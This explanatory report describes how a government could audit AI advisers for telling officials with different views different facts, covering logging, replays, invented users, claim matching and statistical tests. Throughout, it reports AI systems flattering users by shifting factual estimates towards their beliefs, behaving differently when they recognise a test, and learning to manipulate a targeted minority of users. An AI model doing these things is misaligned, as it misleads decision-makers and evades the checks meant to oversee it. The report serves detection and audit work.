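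The separation isn't perfect, because presentation affects judgement. A reader may react differently to a 40% chance of success than to a 60% chance of failure, and may remember the last fact best. For important decisions, it would be safer to include an identical block of text in every answer, with the estimate, the main reasons on each side, the risks and the date, and to personalise only the text around it. Deliberative polls similarly give every participant the same vetted material before they ask their own questions.

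The polls also brought people's opinions closer together, which private chats did not. On Hewitt and colleagues' scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions spread, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the policy chats. The rise was small and not clearly different from that in the control group (*p* = 0.07), so it is at most weak evidence that separate conversations leave people further apart.

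### What governments and developers require

The main US rules on AI neutrality deal with political slant. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate answers in favour of an ideology. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

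The order does not explicitly require that two users get the same answer. The truth-seeking principle arguably implies this, since 65% and 20% can't both be truthful estimates from the same evidence, but a reviewer who saw only one figure might find it defensible. The order also makes an exception for judgements that a user prompts, so a developer could claim that a minister who spent twenty minutes making the hawkish case had prompted a hawkish answer.

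In December 2025, the director of the White House budget office issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), telling agencies to put the two principles into contracts and give staff a way to report answers that violate them. Such reports will rarely catch belief-tailoring, because an official who receives a tailored answer has no reason to complain. Under the guidance, agencies may also ask vendors for bias test results and for tools that compare a model's outputs. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance exempts national security systems, which might well include an adviser used in a naval crisis, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

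The bias test the guidance mentions uses *prompt pairs*, such as requests to defend a left-wing policy and then a right-wing one. Like the developers' own evaluations, it varies the prompt but not the reader, so a model that agrees with everyone could pass easily.

The Department of Energy clause goes further by requiring contractors to repeat their evaluations, normally every year, and to enable the government to log and audit conversations. Contractors must also describe, on request, any system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. The clause still defines neutrality as not systematically favouring a party, ideology or viewpoint. But it calls for government-approved test suites, so the department could probably add tests that compare answers given to different readers without rewriting the clause.

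The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, has loosened the wording of its rule on buying large language models. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that a June 2026 draft would have banned contractors from introducing partisan bias through training data, system prompts or other settings. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government". The last phrase seems broad enough to cover consistency between users, but published accounts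 of the clause don't mention a consistency requirement.

The developer rules closest to the one proposed here are in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Its 2025 versions state that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not change with the user's phrasing, and that a model should not change its stance just to agree with the user. If a model followed these rules, a hawk and a dove who asked the same factual question would get the same facts. It is less clear whether a question about the odds that a rival will back down counts as objective. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls for even-handedness on contested political topics and warns against flattery. Both duties apply to each user separately, so a developer could check them without comparing what two users were told.

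## Collecting answers that can be compared

The rule for acceptable differences applies to officials who asked the same question on the same day, with the same evidence, role and clearance. A saved copy of an answer shows few of these details, so auditors need records of what went into each answer and a way to find or create answers that match in everything except the officials' beliefs.

### What to record with each answer

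Suppose a log shows that on Tuesday the adviser told a hawk there was a 55% chance that the rival would back down, and told a dove 40%. The log includes both conversations in full, but not the documents that the adviser's search tool retrieved. Perhaps the tool found a new report on the rival's fuel shortage in the files of the hawk's ministry, and the dove's ministry has no copy. Then the answers rest on different evidence, and the adviser has not broken the rule. Or perhaps the tool found the same documents for both, and the adviser raised the odds because the hawk had spent the morning arguing for the escort. The log fits both explanations, and a month later nobody can repeat the search because the ministries' files have changed.

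Other missing items leave similar gaps.

| Item to record | What an auditor cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, including the adviser's earlier replies | Whether the official revealed a view or supplied new facts before asking |
| System prompt | Whether a ministry's standing instructions asked for a slant |
| Stored memory | Whether the adviser already knew the official's opinions |
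| Retrieved documents | Whether both answers used the same evidence |
| Model version | Whether an update explains the difference |
| Settings, such as randomness and web search | Whether one official's adviser could look things up and the other's could not |
| Date and time | Whether new intelligence arrived between the two answers |
| Role and clearance | Whether the rule allows the difference |

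Stored memory and retrieved documents are the easiest to lose, because the software rewrites its notes on an official as it learns more, and staff edit documents. The log should hold copies of both as they stood when the official asked, because a link would lead to a later version.

### When departments use different vendors

Models from different companies can interpret the same document differently even when they have no information about the reader. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave several commercial models the same instructions and scoring guide for AI policies. The guide covered national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience.

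One of the documents was a Biden administration rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described it at first as a national security document. With the scoring guide, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audit mechanisms, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. Grok reduced a policy to one dominant subject in nearly two-thirds of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several aims. The study used 91 model policies, and the pattern held in 883 further documents.

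A department that switched from Claude to Grok might therefore stop hearing about a rule's audit requirements. That would be a loss, but not belief-tailoring, because every model received the same prompt. Carvão and colleagues cannot say whether the differences come from training, product design, system prompts or chance, and they warn that updates could narrow or widen them. They also used their own prompts, so the results may differ from what agencies see in daily use.

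Vendor differences are most misleading when they coincide with officials' opinions. Suppose a hawkish defence ministry uses a model that gives everyone an estimate of 60%, and a dovish foreign ministry uses one that gives everyone 30%. A comparison would find higher estimates for hawks, just as it would if one model were tailoring its answers. Auditors can separate the two explanations by putting each ministry's questions to both models, or by comparing only officials who use the same model version. Either way, they need to know which model wrote each answer. Carvão and colleagues recommend that agencies record the model, its version, how staff prompt it and any checks run on it.

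### Officials who happened to ask the same thing

If the records are good, auditors can search them for cases where officials happened to ask the same question. These cases show what the adviser told real people, given their own wording and what it had stored in memory about each of them. The search takes none of the officials' time. Because the audit is planned after the conversations, neither the officials nor the model could have changed their behavior for it.

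In a small group, officials with opposing views rarely ask the same question on the same day. If each of the six committee members has a 10% chance of asking about the rival's intentions on a given day, the chance that at least one of the three hawks and at least one of the three doves will ask that day is only 7% ((1 − 0.9³)²). Larger staffs produce more answers to compare. Britain's Redbox assistant handled about 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025, according to AlgorithmWatch. That is only about five per user, but common questions must have recurred.

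Even closely matched conversations can mislead. One official may have asked because she had just received a new report, so the two conversations differ in evidence as well as in belief. The wording will also differ, and officials often reveal their opinions through it. A striking pair of answers is a good reason to investigate but is rarely conclusive on its own.

### One agreed question on the same day

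A committee can also arrange for its officials to ask the same question. On the morning of the meeting, its secretary asks all six officials to send the adviser an identically worded question, such as "What is the percentage chance that the rival will withdraw its ships within ten days if we send the escort?" Staff then copy the complete answers from the platform, so that no official can leave out part of theirs.

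Having officials ask an agreed question through their real accounts removes differences in wording and timing, and gives the committee the answers before the vote. But neutral wording removes one cue that an adviser could respond to, and starting a new conversation removes another, the twenty minutes of earlier argument. The test would then miss some of the tailoring that officials meet in ordinary use.

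Each official could therefore ask twice, once at the end of an existing conversation about the escort and once in a new conversation with memory switched off. If a hawkish official gets 65% in the old conversation and 42% in the new one, something in the conversation or the memory probably raised the figure. It may have been her opinions or a document she pasted in, and the log should make clear which. Repeating both versions several times would show how much of the gap is chance.

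The agreed question also needs to cover more than the odds. In the false-consensus case, a committee that compared only percentages would have found perfect agreement. The committee should ask the adviser what the escort will do if the rival challenges it.

### Replaying recorded questions

In a replay, auditors resubmit a recorded question after changing or removing details about the user. For example, they might keep the hawk's question, the documents and the model version the same, but replace the memory notes that describe her as a hawk with notes that describe a dove. If they run each version many times, any difference that persists must come from the details they changed. Replays give clearer evidence about cause than any other use of officials' real questions, and they take none of the officials' time.

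The main precedent is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, published in October 2024. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names, which it can learn through its memory feature or from a profile that users write. They took 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users, from late 2023 to early January 2024, and generated new answers to them, varying the user's name to suggest different genders or ethnic groups. The prompts covered 66 tasks, from writing stories to debugging code, and the study compared six models.

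A single pair of answers could not show bias, because the answers also varied by chance. One user had asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, a quarter of pairs would give education projects to the woman's name and engineering projects to the man's, and another quarter would do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero when the name makes no difference. The name did affect the mix of answers to the ECE request, but the effect vanished when they changed "5" projects to "some" projects. An audit that tests only one wording could therefore miss tailoring that occurs with another.

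The researchers found no statistically significant differences in the quality of answers. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of answers to random prompts. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% for story writing in the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. These low rates are weak evidence about belief-tailoring, because a first name reveals much less about someone's opinions than a morning of argument does.

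The study's method is more useful to a government than its results. To limit how much private text people had to read, the company used software to remove personal information and a second language model to compare the answers. The human judges who checked that model's ratings saw only prompts from public collections. The company published only totals and general descriptions. Because of these privacy measures, outsiders cannot reproduce the study.

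Eloundou and colleagues ran into two problems that would also affect an audit of advisers. When they told the comparing model which answer had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem, so whoever compares officials' answers should not know which went to a hawk. Stereotype rates were also about twice as high when the model being tested got the user's name from stored memory as when it got the name from a written profile. A replay that moves an official's details from memory into the question could therefore give the wrong result.

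The study replayed only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something different next, and the rest of the recorded conversation would no longer fit. The study also could not detect whether the chatbot responds to how people write or which subjects they choose, because changing the name leaves both unchanged.

OpenAI's newer method, *deployment simulation*, partly solves the problem of long conversations. It replays real conversations to predict, before a new model is released, how it will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the method keeps the opening of a conversation fixed, often including several turns on each side, and has the new model write only the next reply. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way, all from users who let the company use their data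 to improve its models. In tests with GPT-5 models, the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder.

An audit for belief-tailoring could adapt deployment simulation, which changes the model and keeps the user the same, by changing the user instead. This would raise two difficulties. If the adviser had already slanted its earlier replies towards a hawkish official's views, those replies would stay in the conversation after auditors changed her memory notes. Software that removes names and job titles for privacy may also remove the cues that caused the tailoring.

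OpenAI also tests the simulation itself. Its safety report on GPT-5.6 describes replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with real use. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 30 times in 100,000 real replies, a typical simulation would predict about 20 or 45. Auditors should likewise begin by replaying a sample of records with nothing changed. If the hawk's original answer was 65% and twenty repeats all fall between 35% and 45%, the log is probably missing something that shaped the original answer.

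Removing an official's details does not produce a neutral answer either, because the model may assume a particular kind of reader. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing homework or a retiree, the answers moved by at most 0.035 on their measure of distance from Democrats' views, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. Auditors could use several bland identities like these as a baseline and check that the answers agree. They also need access to the model that produced the original answer, so a government's contract should require the vendor to keep old versions running for a set period.

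### Invented users

Auditors can avoid using private records by inventing officials. Timoneda's scripted users are one example. A language model can also play the user, which lets the conversation develop naturally. *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, used this approach with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated users had political personas but never stated their ideology, and they discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

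Testers can invent far more users than any cabinet has members. For a study of AI political advice in Japan, Hall and Miyazaki created 36,300 voter profiles that differed in gender, region and views on 12 policy issues, according to APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre. A department could run a similar set before any official uses a new release.

Invented users are not fully realistic. An invented defence minister lacks years of stored memory and may argue like a caricature of a hawk. The form of the question can also reveal that it is a test. When Törnberg and Schimmel's models guessed that a researcher was asking, they often cited the multiple-choice format. Scripts based on officials' own wording would help, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model could therefore pass with invented users and still tailor its answers to real officials, so auditors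 need real records too. *AI Pandering* checks whether one of the patterns it reports, chatbots adopting the user's framing, also appears in a public collection of real conversations.

### Separating what officials believe from what they want

Testers can use invented users to separate the effect of what an official wants from the effect of what the official expects. Real records rarely allow this, because most hawks both want the escort to sail and expect the rival to back down. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) use an economic model to show why the distinction matters.

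Their adviser knows more than the reader about a fact that affects the reader's choice. It cares about both accuracy and the reader's welfare as the reader perceives it, so it slants its advice towards what the reader would like to believe. Readers who underestimate the slant mistake it for information. As a result, their political preferences distort their factual beliefs, and they become more divided.

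An official who knows that an adviser tilts its answers can correct for the tilt, but she still learns less than she would from an honest adviser because the answers also vary less with the facts. Suppose the evidence might support either 60% or 20%. An honest adviser reports the correct figure, while a tilting adviser tells a hawkish official 70% in the first case and 60% in the second. Even if she knows exactly how it tilts, the two answers are only 10 points apart instead of 40. If the answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 10 points, she can tell the cases apart 98% of the time with the honest adviser but only 69% of the time with the tilting one. Warning officials about sycophancy would therefore help them interpret the advice but would not restore the lost information. In Egorov and Sonin's model, more sophisticated readers can even cause the adviser to communicate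 less well.

They also show how to measure an adviser's responsiveness to the facts when nobody can change the facts themselves. The method is to vary what users say they want separately from what they say they believe. A simple formula, much cruder than their model, gives the idea:

answer = *r* × *E* + (1 − *r*) × *B* + *T*.

Here *E* is the estimate that the evidence supports, *B* is the user's prior belief and *T* is the tilt towards what the user wants. The number *r* measures responsiveness to the evidence and equals 1 for an honest adviser. Auditors could invent four officials and get these answers:

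| | Believes the chance is 70% | Believes the chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to send the escort | 57% | 41% |
| Wants to keep it in port | 47% | 31% |

Changing the belief by 40 points moves the answer by 16, so 1 − *r* is 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4 and *r* is 0.6. Changing the wish moves the answer by another 10 points. Comparing only an ordinary hawk (57%) with an ordinary dove (31%) would have shown a gap of 26 points, but not how much of it came from the belief and how much from the wish.

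The calculation assumes that the adviser gives the user's belief any weight it doesn't give the evidence, so a model that told everyone 50% whatever the evidence would look perfectly responsive to the evidence. Auditors can catch this by changing the intelligence in an invented file and checking whether the answer changes.

Egorov and Sonin find that political distortion does the most damage when what readers want conflicts with what they believe. An official who wants the escort but doubts that it will work may therefore be at greater risk than a committed hawk. Audits that compare only typical hawks with typical doves would not test for this.

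Some evidence goes against their prediction that advice can polarise readers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave AI advice to participants in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The model was measurably sycophantic, offering more considerations in favour of what people already leaned towards. On average, though, its advice moved them away from their initial leanings, contrary to most predictions in a survey of experts. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect. An adviser could therefore give a hawk and a dove different answers and still bring their views closer together. To check whether it had, auditors would need an estimate that each official wrote down before consulting the adviser.

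### Choosing for a crisis or a routine audit

In a crisis, the best choice is for officials to ask the adviser the same agreed question. This takes minutes, needs no special software, and shows any contradiction to the people about to decide. If the answers diverge and the logs are complete, technical staff can replay the conflicting conversations the same afternoon. Realistic invented users would take too long to design during a crisis, so departments should prepare a set in advance.

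In a routine audit, auditors have time to gather stronger evidence. They can test each new release with invented users and replay a sample of real records every few months. Coincidental matches in the records can suggest which questions to replay, including ones the auditors would not have thought to invent.

### Who may see the records

Outside researchers can do little of this work. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually cannot share real conversations with independent evaluators because the conversations are private. A government that runs its own platform can insist on keeping the records, but its departments keep secrets from each other as well as from the public.

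Public-records law gives access to only a small part of this material. In 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom-of-information request to obtain seven ChatGPT prompts written by the British minister Peter Kyle, including ones that asked for podcasts to appear on and a definition of "digital inclusion". The release showed that such requests can cover a minister's chatbot use, but seven prompts from one person cannot show whether the chatbot told a colleague something else. AlgorithmWatch had no comparable success in Germany or Switzerland. Germany's research and digital ministries both replied that their ministers had not used chatbots in their official roles.

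Such laws in Britain and the United States also let the government withhold national security material and some records of internal policy discussion, which would cover most conversations about a naval crisis. Departments can release only the records they have kept. Governments therefore need their own rules on how long to store these conversations, and an auditor inside the security system who can read them.

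Officials have reasons to resist an audit of their conversations. A minister's questions reveal doubts, gaps in knowledge and half-formed plans that an opponent could use. If she expects colleagues or journalists to read them, she may stop asking or move to a personal account. AlgorithmWatch cites research finding that undocumented use of AI is already widespread in public administration. If officials feared the audit, it would tend to miss the frank conversations in which they reveal their opinions most clearly. A rule that auditors may use the records only to test the adviser, never to judge the official, would reduce this fear but not remove it.

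Every option for who holds the full conversations has drawbacks. The vendor could compare them most easily, but it would be auditing its own product and would learn what every minister is worried about. A prime minister's office would learn what rivals are privately thinking. A small unit with high clearance, answerable to an independent watchdog, would have fewer conflicts of interest, but a central store of the cabinet's questions would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services.

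### Sharing claims without sharing conversations

Departments can avoid a central store by keeping the conversations and passing on only the core claims. The audit unit first sends every department the same short form, listing the questions and the main facts and risks to look for. A reviewer in each department fills in one form per answer. For two officials in the escort case, the forms might contain:

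| Field | Official 3 | Official 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Chance that the rival backs down | Chance that the rival backs down |
| Date and model version | 7 May, version 4.2 | 7 May, version 4.2 |
| Evidence used | Reports A12 and B7 | Reports A12 and B7 |
| Clearance | Secret | Secret |
| Estimate | 65% | 20% |
| Mentions the fuel shortage | Yes | No |
| Mentions the president's pledge | No | Yes |

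The unit can see the contradiction without reading what either official wrote. It then asks both departments to let a reviewer with the right clearance open those two conversations. A separate list of which officials are hawks stays sealed until every department has submitted its forms, so that nobody fills them in to fit a theory.

The forms lose some information. A reviewer will notice a missing fact only if it is on the list, and may not record that one answer mentioned a risk only in its last line. Replacing names with numbers does little to hide people's identities in a committee of six. Some estimates would give clues about secret evidence, so the forms need a security classification too. A department could also fill them in carelessly or leave out an embarrassing answer. The audit unit should therefore check a random sample of forms against the original conversations, inside the department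 that holds them.

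## Measuring the differences and testing whether they follow beliefs

Once auditors have comparable answers, they break each answer into core claims, match the claims across answers, and mark where they differ. They then measure how much one official's answers vary when nothing changes, and test whether any differences beyond that variation follow what the officials already believed.

In the escort case, suppose all six officials ask how likely the rival is to back down. The adviser tells the hawks 62%, 65% and 68%, and the doves 17%, 20% and 23%.

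### Breaking answers into claims

A percentage is easy to pick out, but many core claims are parts of longer sentences. An answer might read: "Although its navy is short of fuel, the rival will probably hold out until the summit, and the escort should be ready to respond." That sentence contains a fact about fuel, a rough probability with a time limit, and a statement about the escort that could mean either firing or turning back.

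Fact-checkers have built tools to extract claims from text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes one called Claimify, which uses a language model to drop sentences that contain nothing checkable, resolve unclear wording from the context where it can, and split the rest into claims that make sense on their own. Metropolitansky and Larson judge such tools on whether each claim follows from the original text, whether the claims cover everything checkable in it, and whether each claim keeps the context it needs. If the adviser wrote "the rival will back down if the escort includes a carrier", the extracted claim "the rival will back down" fails the last test because it omits the condition.

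An audit has to differ from fact-checking in two ways. Claimify discards any sentence whose meaning it cannot determine. Auditors should keep such sentences, because a false consensus can begin with a sentence that a hawk and a dove interpret differently. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs a model to preserve dates, quantities, negation and time limits, which suits an audit, but also to leave out hedges. Auditors should keep the hedges, because a word such as "probably" may be the only indication of probability in an answer.

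The number of claims in a text is partly arbitrary, and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that splitting the same text into a different number changes its score. If software finds twelve claims in the answer given to a hawk and eight in the answer given to a dove, the share of claims that disagree depends on how it split the answers. A fixed list of questions, like the one on the departments' forms, avoids this problem, and auditors can use the extracted claims to find anything missing from the list.

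### Matching claims and marking differences

Two answers rarely make the same claim in the same words or order, and *DECK* (2026) lists matching reworded claims as an open problem. A practical method is to turn each claim into a question, as *IUQ* (2026) does when checking a model's long answers for consistency. For example, a model turns "the rival's navy has fuel for 30 days" into "How many days of fuel does the rival's navy have?" and looks for the answer in the text the other official received.

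If the other text also gives 30 days, the claims agree. If it gives 60, they conflict, and if it doesn't mention fuel, the auditor marks an omission. The auditor has to do this in both directions, because questions drawn from the hawk's answer cannot uncover a fact that only the dove received.

Auditors should compare probabilities by calculation rather than by assigning a label. The estimates of 65% and 20% differ by 45 percentage points. For small risks, the ratio can matter more than the difference. If one official reads that there is a 1% chance of the rival sinking a tanker and another reads 6%, the gap is five points, but the second official has been told the risk is six times as high and may well vote differently. Auditors should record both the difference and the ratio.

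### ConsistencyAI and the limits of similarity scores

Comparing whole answers with a single similarity score is much quicker. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *ConsistencyAI* to test whether models give different people different facts. In November 2025, they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, including gun control, housing costs and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Each request began with one of 100 invented Americans describing their age, sex, home town, job, education, personality and cultural background. Of the 37,500 requests, 95 failed.

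They then used a program called Sentence-BERT to turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers meant to place texts with similar meanings close together. For two embeddings **u** and **v**, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**u** · **v**) ÷ (|**u**| × |**v**|).

Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower. A model's overall score is the average similarity between the answers it gave different people on the same topic.

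The scores ran from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok-4, with a mean of 0.86. The second-lowest model scored 0.79, so Gemini 2.5 Pro alone accounts for about half of the range. Answers were most alike on the US trade deficit (0.92) and least alike on housing costs (0.82). Banyas and colleagues suggest this is because models can take trade figures from one standard official source, while housing data come in many forms. Newer and larger models were not reliably more consistent.

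Some of this variation would occur even if the model always spoke to the same person. As a control, each model answered one invented person 100 times about the health effects of genetically modified food. Twenty of the 25 models gave less similar answers across different people than they gave to this one person. When similarity was measured by the overlap in named organisations and other entities, only 14 of the 25 models gave less similar answers across different people, about the number expected by chance. Banyas and colleagues conclude that the models mostly changed their emphasis and kept a stable core of names. But the control used only one topic and one person, so it does not measure how much answers about housing or gun control vary by chance.

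A low similarity score may reflect simpler wording or failed requests rather than different facts. When asked about security at the US–Mexico border, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card. These answers formed a separate cluster, although adapting an explanation to a young reader is usually acceptable. Mistral Medium 3.1 scored only 0.49 on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, where nearly half of the requests to it ended in errors.

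A high score can also hide a contradiction, which is worse for an audit. Two long briefings on the escort might match word for word except that one says 65% and the other 20%. They could still score high because almost all their text is the same and embedding models are poor at registering the size of a number. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two possible answers that differed only in the figure, for example 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models of the same general type as Sentence-BERT scored 51–55% on single-digit percentages.

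Embedding models seem to respond to how a number is written. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 embedding models on physical measurements. Two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres.

Reversing an instruction can also leave the similarity score high. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a safety check, already in use, that was meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. The check missed all 56 edits that did so, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The study was small and covered one system, and the best embedding models Frias tested separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well. Still, a check that misses such reversals should not be used to decide whether two ministers received the same advice.

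Embeddings are still useful for finding which sentences in two long answers deal with the same subject, but auditors then need to compare the actual sentences. *ConsistencyAI* also provides little direct evidence about belief-tailoring, because its invented people gave their backgrounds but not their opinions on the topics.

### How much answers vary when nothing changes

*Within-user variation* is how much the answers differ when auditors repeat the same official's question with nothing changed. Suppose that, in the escort case, repeated estimates for one official have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Even if the adviser treated two officials identically, their figures would then differ by at least 5 points nearly half the time. An auditor who treated every such gap as tailoring would raise frequent false alarms.

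Given this baseline, the average is also uninformative here. With six answers and a standard deviation of 5 points, the average would typically differ from its true value by about 2 points (5 ÷ √6), so an average of 42.5% is unremarkable when the best estimate is 40%.

The adviser's answers average 65% for hawks and 20% for doves, a gap of 45 points. If the adviser treated both groups alike, the gap between two averages of three answers would typically be about 4 points (5 × √(1/3 + 1/3)). The actual gap is eleven times as large, so random sampling could not plausibly have produced it. Within each group, the figures differ by no more than repetition alone would explain.

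Auditors should measure the variation separately for each question. An adviser might always give the same figure for the rival's fuel stocks while its estimates of the president's intentions vary widely.

### Testing whether the differences follow beliefs

A gap too large to be explained by random sampling could still have an innocent cause, such as one office running an older version of the model. Auditors therefore check whether the high and low figures went to the officials whose beliefs they match. A *permutation test* does this without assuming that the variation follows a particular distribution.

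If the adviser ignores beliefs, any three of the six officials were equally likely to receive the high figures. There are 20 ways to choose three officials from six. For each, auditors take the average figure given to those three and subtract the average given to the rest. The actual division into hawks and doves gives a gap of 45 points, and the next largest gap is 19. The *p-value* is the share of divisions that produce a gap at least as large as the actual one, here 1 in 20, or 0.05.

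Suppose the adviser gave out the same six figures differently, telling the hawks 62%, 65% and 17%, and the doves 68%, 20% and 23%. The answers vary as much as before, far more than random sampling would explain. But the hawks' average is now 48% and the doves' 37%, and ten of the 20 divisions give a gap of at least 11 points, so the p-value is 0.5. Something is wrong with the adviser, perhaps a search tool that finds a key report for some officials and not others, but the figures are not evidence that its answers depend on the officials' beliefs.

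Small committees limit how low the p-value can go. With three hawks and three doves, even a gap of 90 points could not give a p-value below 0.05, and researchers usually want one below that. This limit is for a *one-sided* test, which counts only gaps in the expected direction. A test that also counts gaps in the other direction can't give a p-value below 0.10.

| Hawks and doves | Ways to divide them | Smallest one-sided p-value |
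|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 6 and 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reached such a floor. It compared how eight models answered a political questionnaire with how they voted on real Swiss referendums, and found p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with eight models.

Barmettler's study also shows that language, like a ministry's choice of vendor, can produce differences that merely coincide with officials' beliefs. Given the official referendum summaries, Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of proposals in German and 94% in Italian. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the votes. If a Swiss committee's Italian speakers favoured a proposal that its German speakers opposed, Llama's answers could match each group's beliefs solely because of the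 language it was using.

Auditors can deal with this by swapping the labels only among officials who share a language, ministry or model version. In a committee of six, that may leave very few possible swaps. If all three hawks work in the defence ministry and all three doves work elsewhere, no analysis of their original answers can separate the effect of belief from that of the ministry.

### Adding evidence with replays and more questions

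Randomised replays solve both problems. Each run of a recorded question is randomly assigned a version of the adviser's notes that describes the official as either a hawk or a dove, so the belief cannot be correlated with ministry or language. The number of runs also doesn't depend on the size of the committee. With six runs of each version, there are 924 ways to assign the versions to the runs, and with ten of each there are 184,756.

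Timoneda originally planned three conversations for each combination of system, topic and user, but raised the number to 50 before the main analysis. The number of runs an audit needs depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. If the standard deviation is 5 points, about 16 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift at the usual 0.05 threshold, while a 2-point shift requires about 98 runs of each version for the same chance.

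Replays can also show which cue the adviser responds to. Like Fu and colleagues, auditors could vary two cues and test all four combinations. The cues here would be an official's job title and stated view. If the estimate rises by 20 points when the official argues for the escort but stays the same when only the job title changes, removing job titles from prompts will not fix the problem.

Auditors could replay each of the six officials' questions many times with both sets of notes, because replaying one hawk's question a hundred times only shows how the adviser handles that question. If beliefs made no difference, the chance that the hawkish notes would produce the higher average for all six questions would be 1/2⁶, or about 0.016.

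Asking the real committee more questions adds less evidence than it appears to. If the same three officials are hawks on every question, there are still only 20 ways to split the committee into hawks and others. Treating five questions as five independent tests would be a mistake, because one lasting difference between ministries, such as better files on the rival's navy, could raise the hawks' figures on all five.

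Questions that divide the committee differently help more. Suppose the officials also ask whether the rival would honour a ceasefire, and one hawk and one dove change sides on this question. Each official then has a pair of views, and there are 180 different ways to distribute those pairs among six people (6! ÷ (2! × 2!)). If the actual arrangement fits the adviser's two sets of answers better than every other arrangement, the p-value is 1/180, or about 0.006.

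With replays, testers can randomly assign the notes separately for each question, so the numbers of possible assignments multiply. Three runs of each version on one question allow 20 assignments, two such questions allow 400, and three allow 8,000.

### Finding a few targeted officials

The tests so far measure patterns across a whole group. Rarer cases are worth checking for too, because in an experiment by Williams and colleagues, models learned to manipulate only the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation. If an adviser adds 45 points to its estimate for one hawk in 50, the hawks' average rises by only 0.9 points.

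Suppose that the adviser targets 1 official in 50 across a large government, and auditors check 50 officials at random. The chance that they miss every targeted official is

0.98⁵⁰ = 36%.

If 2% of officials are targets, auditors need to sample 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one target, since 149 is the smallest *n* for which 0.98ⁿ is below 5%. In a department of 200 people with four targets, 105 are enough, because each person the auditors rule out makes the next more likely to be a target.

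The auditors' tests may miss tailoring even when the sample includes a targeted official. If the tests detect it in only 80% of targeted officials, the auditors need to sample about 186 people from the large government. A random sample may also be the wrong choice, because anyone who wanted to influence a decision would target the people who make it. Auditors should therefore check every minister and senior adviser and sample only the rest.

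When targeting is rare, each official's answer can be compared with the identity-blind answer, which the model gives without knowing who is asking. For 200 officials, this takes 200 comparisons and shows directly which official received a different answer. Checking every pair of answers would take 19,900 comparisons (200 × 199 ÷ 2), and a single odd answer would show up in 199 of them, so one problem could be mistaken for many.

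Each comparison needs repeated runs. For 200 officials, 20 replays with each official's details and 20 without would come to 8,000 runs, about a fifth of the number of requests in *ConsistencyAI*.

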